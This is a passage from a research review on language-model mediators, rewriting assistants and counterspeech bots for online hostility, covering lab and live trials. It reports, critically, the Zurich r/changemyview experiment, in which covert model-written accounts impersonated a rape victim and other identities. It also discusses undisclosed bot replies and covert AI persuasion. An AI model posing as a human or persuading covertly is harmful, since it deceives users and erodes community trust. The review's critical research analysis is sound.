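Hale and colleagues also compared GPT-4's interventions with those of novices, people recruited online with no particular training as mediators. The novices read finished disputes and decided where to step in and what to write. The researchers then picked 20 disputes in which both the novice and GPT-4 had chosen to intervene.

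The judges were 106 other online workers. Each saw one dispute up to the point of each intervention, along with the message and the reason for sending it. They did not know which intervention came from GPT-4. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's intervention and 35 preferred the novice's. They also rated GPT-4's higher for the chance of a resolution (7.4 against 6.3 out of 10), timing (7.7 against 7.0) and justification (7.5 against 6.6).

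Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already published this finding in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The comparison also left out every dispute in which only one of the two chose to intervene, where their judgments about timing differed most. The judges, like the readers in the study by Govers and colleagues, were only predicting how other people would react.

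Hale and colleagues had 98 novices mediate live disputes between 98 pairs of buyers and sellers. When the novices stepped in, 81% of disputes ended in a deal, compared with 77% when they stayed silent, and the difference was not significant. The novices also had a higher opinion of their help than the buyers and sellers did.

Afterwards, GPT-4o read the same disputes with the mediators' messages removed and marked where it would have stepped in. The researchers scored how closely each novice's timing matched the model's, giving partial credit for near misses. Disputants were more satisfied with the outcome, the process and the relationship when the match was closer. In the half of disputes with the closest match, 11% ended without a deal, compared with 29% in the other half. The link between timing and deals fell just short of statistical significance. Significantly fewer disputes ended without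 a deal when the novice and the model chose to step in for the same kinds of reason, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand.

Novices whose timing matched the model's may have done better because their disputes were easier, so the result doesn't show that novices should copy the model. In an easy dispute, the model and the novice would both rarely step in, so their timing would match, and the dispute would end well anyway. In a bitter one, the model might recommend stepping in many times while the novice did so only once or twice. Their timing would then differ greatly, and the dispute might fail whatever the mediator did. The researchers' measure makes this problem worse by adding up the differences over the whole conversation. A fairer test would randomly assign some novices to follow the model's advice.

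No disputant in either study dealt with a model mediator. Hale and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conclude that researchers must test a model directly between two people before they can say how well it mediates.

### A model in a live dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch tested mediation in disputes with only one human party. They had 164 people play the seller, with GPT-4o always playing the buyer, and gave each person a novice mediator, a model mediator or none. For the model mediator, a smaller version of GPT-5 monitored the chat and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the full GPT-5 wrote a message.

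| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Negative emotion in seller's messages, before and after the mediator wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 55 | 47% | 0.24 → 0.18 |
| None | 59 | 54% | No significant change |
| Novice | 50 | 58% | No significant change |

For the disputes without a mediator, the last column uses the points at which the smaller model would have called for a message. Sellers became calmer and their messages more positive after the model mediator wrote, but the differences in how many disputes failed could easily be due to chance.

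Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions. Its anger scores correlated moderately with people's (0.58), but its fear scores barely did (0.03), and both went into the figure for negative emotion. The result is still encouraging because anger is more relevant here than fear. It covers what sellers wrote shortly after a message from the mediator, not how they behaved after the dispute.

The model suggested a trade at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for the novice mediators. In one dispute, the model proposed that the buyer post a brief apology while the seller removed a review and gave some store credit. A novice told both sides only that they would have to compromise. When the buyer and seller cared about different things, the model's disputes tended to end in better deals overall than the novices' did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

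Using GPT-4o as the buyer probably made these disputes unusually hard to resolve. More than half failed without a mediator, compared with about one in five of the original KODIS disputes, in which people played both parts. Hale and Gratch used a model partly to create disputes that needed a mediator. A human buyer might have softened sooner, or might have resented the mediator in ways that GPT-4o did not.

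### Private or public, one side or both, early or late

No study has compared private rewording with public mediation in the same argument. Writers can refuse private help without losing face, and can correct it if it misstates their opinion. It can also stop an insult before anyone reads it. But it works only for people who use it, and about a quarter of the participants who received considerate suggestions from Huq and colleagues' assistant never sent one.

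A public mediator reaches those people too. It can also propose something based on what both sides want, as the model did with the apology and the store credit. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford, describes a public design in which a model writes statements for a group to vote on between rounds of discussion, then suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations, and the effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. Comment threads usually lack the rounds that this design relies on.

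Argyle and colleagues found that helping only one person can improve the other's experience. But for both people to feel understood, both probably need to receive considerate messages. If everyone has an assistant, however, the model may write much of the conversation. In Huq and colleagues' considerate condition, it wrote 37% of all messages, and people sent nearly all of its suggestions unedited. The heaviest users also posted the most. Two neighbours who both rely on an assistant could exchange polite messages written by the model without thinking any better of each other.

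The evidence is weakest on when to step in. Argyle and colleagues' assistant started with the first substantial message, whether or not anyone had been rude, and people who received more suggestions showed larger gains in reciprocity. Hale and colleagues' mediators waited for signs of trouble, and the researchers suggest that stepping in sooner might work better. Nobody has randomly assigned arguments to receive the same kind of help either early or late. Early help interrupts many conversations that would have been fine without it, though this is less of a nuisance when only the writer sees the help.

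That favours private help early and public help late. Before Ana posts her comment about the cycle lane, an assistant could suggest cutting "Selfish idiots" but keeping her fear for the shops. If she posts it anyway, the assistant could suggest a similar edit to Ben before he calls her a heartless moron. A public mediator would step in only if they kept insulting each other.

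## Consent, disclosure and legitimate anger

People can turn off a rewriting assistant they dislike, but not a mediator that replies to them in public, where others can watch it correct them. Before a model replies to people who didn't ask for it, someone has to decide whose permission is needed, what people must be told about the model, when it should leave an angry person alone, and who may change its instructions.

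### The r/changemyview experiment

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment shifts their view, they can award its author a "delta". The forum enforces civility and bans undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts posing as ordinary users to post comments written by language models. Counts range from about 1,500 to 1,800 comments.

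The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment. Models wrote the first kind from the post alone. For the second, they also used the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. A model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas wrote the third. For each comment, the system generated 16 replies, a model judge chose one, and a researcher checked it for harm.

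The three kinds earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. Profiling people therefore raised the rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The comparison with human commenters is shaky because the researchers left out the posts that had since disappeared from the forum, more than half of the 1,061 they had answered. They didn't measure hostility.

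The moderators heard about the experiment only after it had ended. They told the forum on 26 April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) and said they would have refused if asked. The bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to analyse 1,532 of the comments, and it identified a first-person claim to an identity in 43% of them. According to the experiment's draft paper, a researcher had reviewed every comment.

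The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part or be profiled. They also said that the university's ethics committee had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it. They added, "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, made a similar point in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

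The researchers replied that "an unaware setting was necessary", according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Real manipulators don't ask for consent, so a study of volunteers can't show how people behave when they don't suspect anything. The researchers added that their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible among the forum's 7,000. They had also told the moderators that people came there for counterarguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

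The scientific part of this defence is a reasonable explanation of why the researchers couldn't warn individual users, but not of why they couldn't ask the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. It doesn't explain the invented rape victim either. Some research on harmful persuasion has been done with consent. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI that might tell them false things, and those exposed to false claims received corrections before they left.

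The university's ethics committee had raised concerns a year earlier. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers in April 2024 to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but defended publication, calling the risks minimal.

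Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Public criticism led the researchers to apologise, drop their plans to publish and stop using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

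The larger project was meant to find out whether AI could reduce polarisation, but researchers with good intentions still need permission. People running a public mediator can't get consent from everyone beforehand, because anyone can join a thread. They can get permission from the forum's moderators, announce the mediator at the top of the thread and let people opt out. People running a private chatbot can ask each user first, as Foote and colleagues did by inviting Reddit users to talk. Reading someone's old posts to work out how to calm them should need separate permission, and the Zurich results suggest that it may not help much.

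### Telling people it's a bot

In *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot could influence a discussion even when its name showed that it was an AI. Designers may still be tempted to hide a bot because they expect people to ignore advice from a machine. Cho and colleagues' Socratic prompt, for example, told the model to write as a real human Reddit user.

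The researchers put paid participants in the UK into ten-minute group chats about whether healthcare should use AI. They had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. Two, five and eight minutes into a chat, the bot chose one that nobody had raised and asked, "Have you considered...?" In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, the researchers varied the bot's name. The argument counts in the table leave out the bot's messages. The last column shows how far each group differed from the groups without a bot, in standard deviations.

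| Bot's name | Distinct arguments per group | How well represented people felt |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | -0.07 (not significant) |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | -0.15 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | -0.19 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | -0.19 |

The moderator labelled as AI led people to raise more arguments than they did without a bot. The increase per person was 0.15 standard deviations with the label and 0.23 without it. This difference wasn't significant, but the label may have slightly weakened the effect. Both moderators made people feel less well represented, perhaps because the bot raised points that didn't fit the conversation.

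This finding only partly applies to calming people. A good argument is useful whoever makes it, but sympathy may help only if it is sincere. If a bot tells Ana that it understands her fear of losing the bakery, she may doubt that it can. The topic of the chats was also fairly uncontroversial, and nobody in them had just been insulted.

Hruschka and Appel's participants knew they were arguing with an AI, and its manner still affected how they felt about their opponents. But they had signed up for a study, unlike the Reddit users who resented being approached by a chatbot. Labelling a mediator as an AI is therefore probably harmless if it asks questions or proposes a trade, but riskier if it relies on validating people's feelings. Nobody seems to have tested the same calming reply in hostile threads with and without a label.

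Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots and other interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception where this is obvious from the context, but a mediator called Alex in a comment thread is unlikely to qualify. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that the law covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so it also applies to American platforms with users there.

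Companies that provide these systems must also put machine-readable marks on generated text. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has passed, so both duties apply to old and new systems.

The rules still leave gaps. Ana knows when she is using a rewriting assistant, but Ben may never learn that a model worded the apology he receives. The rules are also hard to enforce. Reddit only asks users to prove they are human when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). In the Zurich experiment, the site hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, but the other 13 carried on for months.

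A label also doesn't reveal a bot's instructions. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure is not enough and that independent auditors should examine how such systems make themselves credible. In their analysis, 75% of the covert comments appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and a labelled bot could do the same.

### When people have a right to be angry

Ben is angry because a van nearly killed him. The group can tell from his anger how serious this was, and if a bot asks him to soften his tone, the danger may sound like just another inconvenience, like the parking. People who are happy with the street as it is will usually find it easier to stay calm, so a demand for calm favours them.

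The unfairness is worse when one person is attacking another. Suppose a man politely writes that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, and a woman on welfare replies, "You're a disgusting snob." A mediator that responds only to hostility would correct her and leave him alone, because only she used an insult. Such cases may be common, since nearly half the intolerant comments in Rossini's sample were civil. A more even-handed reply, such as "You both feel strongly, so let's keep this respectful," would still treat an attack on her rights and her reaction to it as equally bad. If a model did this in thousands of threads, people would learn that they can say almost anything about others if they say it politely.

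The best reply is that a mediator can respond to hostility without suppressing anger. Ben could write, "I'm furious. A van nearly killed me and we're talking about parking." That message contains no insult, and a mediator should leave it alone. Calling Ana a heartless moron lets her answer the insult instead of the point about the van. Platforms already police tone, often more crudely than a mediator would. Deleting Ben's comment would remove his account of the near miss along with the insult, whereas a mediator's reply would leave the comment up.

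This reply works for Ana and Ben, who both have a real worry and have both been rude, but not for the woman on welfare. She needs someone to say that her right to vote isn't a matter of tone, and a mediator isn't supposed to take sides. The model should either address the man's comment first or leave the thread to a human moderator. Sun and colleagues' rule against sorting people into right and wrong suits a chatbot that has heard only one side of a story, but it would be a bad one here. A mediator can stay neutral about a cycle lane and still say plainly that one person has threatened another.

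Calming people also risks weakening their opinions. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that moderating opinions is the wrong aim for disputes such as abortion, where each side has a coherent moral position and there may be no principled middle ground. They add that people can be hostile even over small differences.

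They also question what a change in opinion means. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or have deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative. Counting every such move as success "risks treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement". Walter's chatbot, which moved people towards the midpoint on Ukraine, is open to this criticism. Its effect was still there a month later, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation, but deference remains possible.

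Their alternative draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that opposing views are worth hearing because they may be right or partly right, and because answering even a wrong one helps people understand why they believe what they do. The paper's prototype, CONSIDER, first asks for a user's opinion and reasons. A separate model then writes a profile of someone who disagrees, so the chatbot has a fixed position to argue from and is less likely to drift into agreement. After the argument, the user gets a summary of where the two sides agreed and differed. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't yet have evidence that it works. They warn that it could harden people's views, upset vulnerable users or become a substitute for talking to other people.

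CONSIDER is for people who choose to argue, so it doesn't solve the problem of unwanted mediation. But it suggests that if a mediator reduces insults and people's opinions also become milder, the platform should find out why before calling the result a success.

### The same model can provoke or persuade

Anyone who can instruct a model to calm people can also instruct it to provoke them. Experiments with other aims provide some evidence that this can work. In the study by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, mocking replies written by GPT-4 drew more disrespectful answers, and Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot seems to have made people colder towards their opponents. The effect on live forums is less certain, because an experiment that tried to start fights there would be hard to justify.

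There is much more evidence on persuasion. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across almost 19,000 conversations. The models' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match a model limited to human speed and message length. Models have talked people into conspiracy theories, but ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that fact-based conversations with a chatbot weakened such beliefs, and that the effect lasted.

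Hidden persuasion may be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a long political argument.

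A mediator falls between these cases. It has less time to persuade than a chatbot in a long conversation, but it posts when people are already discussing the issue, and they expect it to be neutral. If the council ran the mediator in Ana and Ben's group and instructed it to favour the cycle lane, that would be an abuse of trust even if nobody changed their mind. Publishing the instructions and every change to them would make this harder to hide. Outside auditors could also swap the two sides' positions in test threads and check whether the mediator treats both sides the same way.

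### What a platform can choose

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Use only human moderators | People can judge a grievance and answer for their decisions. | The work is draining, and removing comments leaves the quarrel unresolved. |
| Offer a private rewriting assistant | The writer decides whether to use it and can reject its suggestions. | Hostile people may not want it, and readers may not know about it. |
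| Invite people to a private chatbot | They can decline, and nobody is watching. | It usually arrives after the insult, and some people will resent the invitation. |
| Let forums adopt a labelled mediator | It reaches people who would never ask for help, and a forum can remove it. | Individual users haven't agreed to it, and it may rebuke the wrong person. |
| Put a labelled mediator in every forum | Every forum gets help, including those with few moderators. | It overrides forums that want only human conversation, and one bad instruction affects everyone. |

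The rewriting assistant is the easiest to justify, because the person it tries to influence can refuse each suggestion. A mediator in forums that ask for one is also defensible if moderators can switch it off and users can appeal to a person. Putting one in every forum is much harder to defend, because r/changemyview's moderators objected to losing a human space as well as to being deceived. Wherever a mediator runs, it should leave users alone when they tell it to, even if they say so rudely.

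## Trials on live platforms

Trials on live platforms have had less encouraging results than the experiments on chatbots and rewriting assistants. Most participants in those experiments were paid, and few had just insulted anyone. On a live platform, people can ignore a model, swear at it or leave, and researchers can check what they post weeks later.

### A private chatbot for people whose comments were removed

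Foote and colleagues tested their private chatbots on Reddit between August 2023 and April 2024. They approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven subreddits agreed to take part. The largest was r/aww, a cute-picture forum with 37 million members, and the smallest was r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000. Users of r/unitedstatesofindia and r/india made up 41% of the participants.

People qualified if moderators had removed one of their comments and Perspective had scored its toxicity at 0.7 or higher, or at 0.85 or higher if a program rather than a person had removed it. A comment could meet both conditions without attacking another participant. In a random sample of ten that the researchers published, some comments plainly insult another user, but one calls politicians stupid and another is a joke with swearing in it. The trial therefore included some people who had little hostility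 to reduce.

The researchers invited 7,393 people, and 893 agreed to take part. They then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot or to a control group, which heard nothing more. Assigning people after they agreed meant that both groups contained only people who had accepted the invitation, which matters because people who agree to discuss their behaviour probably differ from those who ignore the invitation.

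| Bot | Wave | People | Opening question | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | First | 106 | Why did you write the removed comment? | Explain why it was inappropriate |
| Storytelling | First | 98 | Same | Explain through stories about toxic comments |
| Norms | First | 101 | Same | Explain how it broke the community's norms |
| Productive conversations | Second | 135 | What makes online conversations productive or unproductive? | Be casual and help the person reflect on their behaviour in general |
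| Not proud | Second | 113 | Have you ever behaved online in ways you aren't proud of? | Same |

The control groups had 91 people in the first wave and 249 in the second. The two second-wave bots used the same prompt and differed only in their opening question. Early participants talked to GPT-3.5 and later ones to GPT-4, but the researchers did not assign the models at random. Conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side over 21 minutes.

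### Fewer hostile conversations, or fewer hostile people?

The researchers started the second wave because too many conversations in the first had become arguments about the removed comment. They changed the invitation, the opening question and the prompt at the same time. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, while the second asked people to talk about how they interact on Reddit.

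The researchers' count of 553 conversations includes everyone assigned to a bot, but only 457 people answered the bot's opening question. The percentages for hostile and reflective conversations are based on those 457. The last two rows of the table show the estimated number of conversations of each kind that 1,000 invitations would have produced if everyone who agreed had been given a bot.

| | First wave | Second wave |
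|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Assigned to a bot | 305 | 248 |
| Answered the opening question | 272 | 185 |
| Hostile conversations | 29% | 11% |
| Reflective conversations | 12% | 34% |
| Hostile, per 1,000 invitations | 51 | 8 |
| Reflective, per 1,000 invitations | 21 | 23 |

The second wave produced hardly any more reflective conversations per invitation than the first; the main difference was that it produced fewer hostile ones. The gentler invitation may have put off people who would have been hostile, since it no longer gave them a chance to dispute their comment's removal. The new bots may also have handled people better. Because everything changed at once, the trial can't separate these explanations, and designers who copy the second prompt but keep the first invitation can't count on hostility falling to 11%.

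"Reflective" is also a broad label, covering both people who were sorry and wanted to change and people who understood their behaviour and were content with it. One participant wrote that they "enjoy being able to vent out vitriol". Conversations with people from r/tifu, where users tell stories about their own mistakes, were about 10 percentage points more likely to be reflective than those with people from r/aww.

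### What the trial could have missed

Foote and colleagues compared participants' behaviour in the four weeks before and after the comment's removal. They measured how much people posted, the average toxicity score of their comments, and the share of comments that scored at least 0.5. They also recorded whether moderators removed another comment afterwards and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. No bot significantly changed any of these measures.

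A result that isn't significant can mean that the bots had no effect, or that the trial had too few people to detect one. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, helps distinguish the two. The table combines all the bots in each wave and compares them with the control group. Negative numbers mean that the groups with bots had better results than the control group.

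| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score, in standard deviations | -0.09 (-0.32 to 0.15) | 0.05 (-0.13 to 0.22) |
| Had another comment removed, in percentage points | -2.4 (-13.2 to 8.4) | 0.2 (-8.0 to 8.5) |
| Suspended by Reddit, in percentage points | Not measured | -0.8 (-6.3 to 4.6) |

In the second wave, roughly 58% of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks. The interval for the bots' effect runs from a cut to about 50% to a rise to about 66%, so they almost certainly didn't halve the rate. Their effect on suspensions is less clear. About 10% of the control group were suspended, and the data would fit a cut to between 3% and 4%.

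The intervals for individual bots are wider still. The storytelling bot had the most promising estimate, a fall of 7 percentage points in the share of people who had a comment removed, but its interval runs from a 20-point fall to a 6-point rise. The comparisons also include people who never answered their bot, about a quarter of those assigned to one in the second wave, so the effect on people who did answer could be somewhat larger than these intervals suggest.

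The trial rules out a large improvement but not a small one. A small improvement could be worthwhile on a site the size of Reddit, because each additional conversation costs very little to run.

### Why good conversations changed so little

Foote and colleagues find it most compelling that the people who had good conversations were rarely toxic anyway, so they had little room to improve. People with more toxic histories were more likely to have hostile conversations, but the link was weak. A person whose earlier comments averaged 0.1 higher on the toxicity score was only about 3 percentage points more likely to have one. (The article's text gives a far larger effect, which doesn't match its table.) Less toxic people also seemed more likely to have reflective conversations, but that difference was not significant.

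The removal figures count against this explanation too. Well over half of the control group had another comment removed within a month, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Moderators remove comments for many reasons, so some of the removed comments may have been off-topic rather than rude. But in the first wave, people who had reflective conversations were if anything more likely than others to have another comment removed, although this could easily be chance.

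The average could also have stayed the same because some people improved while others got worse. The researchers checked for this and found that neither hostile nor reflective conversations predicted any change in behaviour. With only about 100 conversations of each kind, they could have missed a modest link.

People may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or meant what they said but failed to follow through. Many participants already knew that their comments were toxic, so they didn't lack understanding. Failure to follow through seems the most plausible explanation, given how easily a bad mood and a few nasty comments turned ordinary people into trolls in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Ben might agree with a chatbot that insults achieve nothing, then call someone a moron a few days later after another near miss with a van.

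A prompt at the moment of posting may reduce hostility more than a conversation days later. Foote and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which asking people to reconsider a post before sending it reduced offensive content. They also suggest asking participants for a commitment, sending follow-up messages, and reversing bans for people who talk in good faith. The chance to have a ban reversed would give the most hostile users a reason to talk, though it would also give them an incentive to fake remorse.

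Newer models might not help much, because people's behaviour didn't change even though their conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were often good. Those models are long out of date, but their replies were calm and many people thanked them for their advice.

### Public replies written by people

Researchers had tested counterspeech written by people before anyone used language models to answer hateful posts publicly. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to one of four groups. One group received a reply that appealed to empathy, another a reply that warned of consequences, and a third a reply that used humour. The fourth group received no reply.

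Empathy worked best, though its effects were small. It increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. The Reddit chatbot trial could easily have missed a 0.1 reduction, since both of its intervals for toxicity include a reduction of that size. The two results are therefore compatible, although the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

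In a follow-up study, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) replied to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies asked the sender to imagine being in the minority's position, some asked them to recall being attacked online themselves, and some described a minority member's experience. Others only expressed disapproval.

In the control group, 5.1% of senders deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who received one of the three perspective replies, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Among senders who received a disapproving reply, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not significantly more than in the control group. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.3% of posts by people who had received a perspective reply and 0.6% of posts by the control group. That difference was not significant,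 so the earlier finding about later behaviour has not been clearly replicated.

The experiment got more people to delete their xenophobic tweets, but it would have looked like a failure if it had measured only what senders wrote back. Of their 418 answers to the replies, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied, and the rest were neutral. People may find it easier to back down quietly than to admit in public that they were wrong.

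The audience also seemed to react. Tweets that received a perspective reply got 0.9 likes on average, compared with 2.0 for tweets that didn't. The difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests, and part of it arose because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes.

### Public replies written by a model

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 model-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Among tweets with at least ten views, the replies reduced engagement by more than 20%. Lower engagement is useful for stopping hateful posts from spreading, but it measures only how readers behaved, and the people who wrote the tweets may go on posting the same things.

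In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested how replies affect people who post hate speech. In June and July 2024, they randomly assigned 2,664 such users of X (formerly Twitter) to receive one of four kinds of reply or none. Two kinds appealed to empathy, and two warned of consequences such as damage to the person's reputation. For each approach, some people received one of five fixed messages written by people, and others received a message that Llama 3 had tailored to their post. The replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users and did not disclose that a model had written any of the messages.

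Over the next two weeks, the researchers checked who had deleted the original post, counted new hateful posts and compared toxicity scores with those from the two weeks before.

| Reply | Deleted the post | New hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Empathy, fixed | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Empathy, Llama 3 | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Warning, fixed | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
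| Warning, Llama 3 | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the fixed warning clearly helped, reducing hateful posts by about one per person (p = 0.022). People who received Llama's empathetic reply were significantly less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply. Llama's warnings led to more hateful posts than the fixed warnings, and its empathetic replies led to more toxicity than the fixed empathetic ones. None of the replies significantly changed toxicity compared with not replying.

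"May backfire" is a fair description, but the evidence is thin. If the five groups were about equal in size, the difference in deletions between Llama's empathy and no reply is roughly 20 people versus 38. Four of the 18 main comparisons fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, when about one would by chance alone, but none of the four would survive a standard correction for multiple tests.

Some of the bad results also have nothing to do with AI. The fixed empathetic messages, which people had written, reduced deletions almost as much as Llama's did (p = 0.055). Hangartner and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern, in which empathy worked and warnings didn't. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile between the two experiments and that its users feared fewer consequences. That could explain why empathy stopped working, but not why warnings started to work.

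The researchers also suspect that people recognised the tailored replies as a machine's work and resented them, but they didn't ask anyone, so this is a guess. Every fixed message came from a person and every tailored one from a model, so the trial can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using a model. The tailoring itself could be the problem, because a stranger who discusses the details of someone's post invites an argument about them, whereas a short standard warning gives the person little to argue with. Adding tailored replies written by people would have helped to show whether the use of a model was the cause.

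Readers' opinions of such replies are also a poor guide to whether the replies reduce hostility. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compares replies tailored to the user, the conversation and the community, but measures only their perceived quality.

The hostility in these experiments also differs from that in an ordinary quarrel. Hate speech attacks a group, and Bär and colleagues excluded anyone whose hateful post was a reply, so unlike Ben, whom Ana had insulted, these users had not been insulted first. The Reddit experiment in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* is closer to a quarrel, since its bot answered people who had just posted an insult. Some kinds of reply lowered those people's later rate of insults, but humans had written the replies. No live trial described here has shown that model-written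 replies make hostile users behave better afterwards.

Replies that state a plain opinion without insults may work better than empathy or warnings. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years, starting in 2015. The least hate and toxicity followed these replies, even when the opinion wasn't backed by facts. The researchers matched similar discussions but did not assign the replies, so calmer discussions may have attracted calmer people. A model could easily be told to write this way, and a trial like the one on X could test whether its replies reduce hostility.

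A platform could also have people write the replies with the model's help. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, based on a 2025 workshop in Munich, recommends this mainly for people who are unsure how to respond. The model could find hateful posts, help someone decide whether to answer, suggest wording and help them cope with the responses they get. The person would still choose what to say, and would have some knowledge of the community that the model lacks.

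### r/politics after ChatGPT

Users can have a chatbot write their comments even if no platform runs a mediator. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examines whether this practice changed discussion on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. No one had instructed ChatGPT to calm the discussion, so any change would be a side effect of how it normally writes.

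The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They scored each comment's political slant from -1 to 1 according to whether its phrases were more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence", for example, counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They then compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Because political talk varies with the season, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

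effect = (change in the ChatGPT year) − (change in the previous year)

This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates the effect of ChatGPT only if comments would otherwise have changed in the same way in both years. By this calculation, liberal-leaning users' comments became more liberal by 0.0030, conservative-leaning users' comments became more conservative by 0.0026, and hostility fell in both groups.

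The finding about slant is doubtful. Liberals' average slant moved by only -0.0001 in the ChatGPT year. Nearly all of the effect comes from the previous year, when their average moved 0.0029 towards the conservative end. The result for conservatives has the same problem.

The way the researchers sorted people probably explains this. They labelled users liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and December 2021, a period that overlaps with the "before" months of the previous year. Someone with no strong politics who happened to write about gun violence that autumn and gas prices that winter would be labelled liberal and then appear to move right. In the ChatGPT year, neither the "before" nor the "after" months overlap with the sorting period, so the sorting would not create this apparent shift.

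The researchers' checks support this explanation. They repeated the calculation with false release dates, when there should have been no effect. The table shows the results for liberal-leaning users, where negative numbers mean more liberal.

| Date tested | Change in that year | Change a year earlier | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (real) | -0.0001 | +0.0029 | -0.0030 |
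| 30 November 2021 (false) | +0.0030 | -0.0003 | +0.0033 |
| 30 May 2022 (false) | +0.0003 | -0.0033 | +0.0036 |

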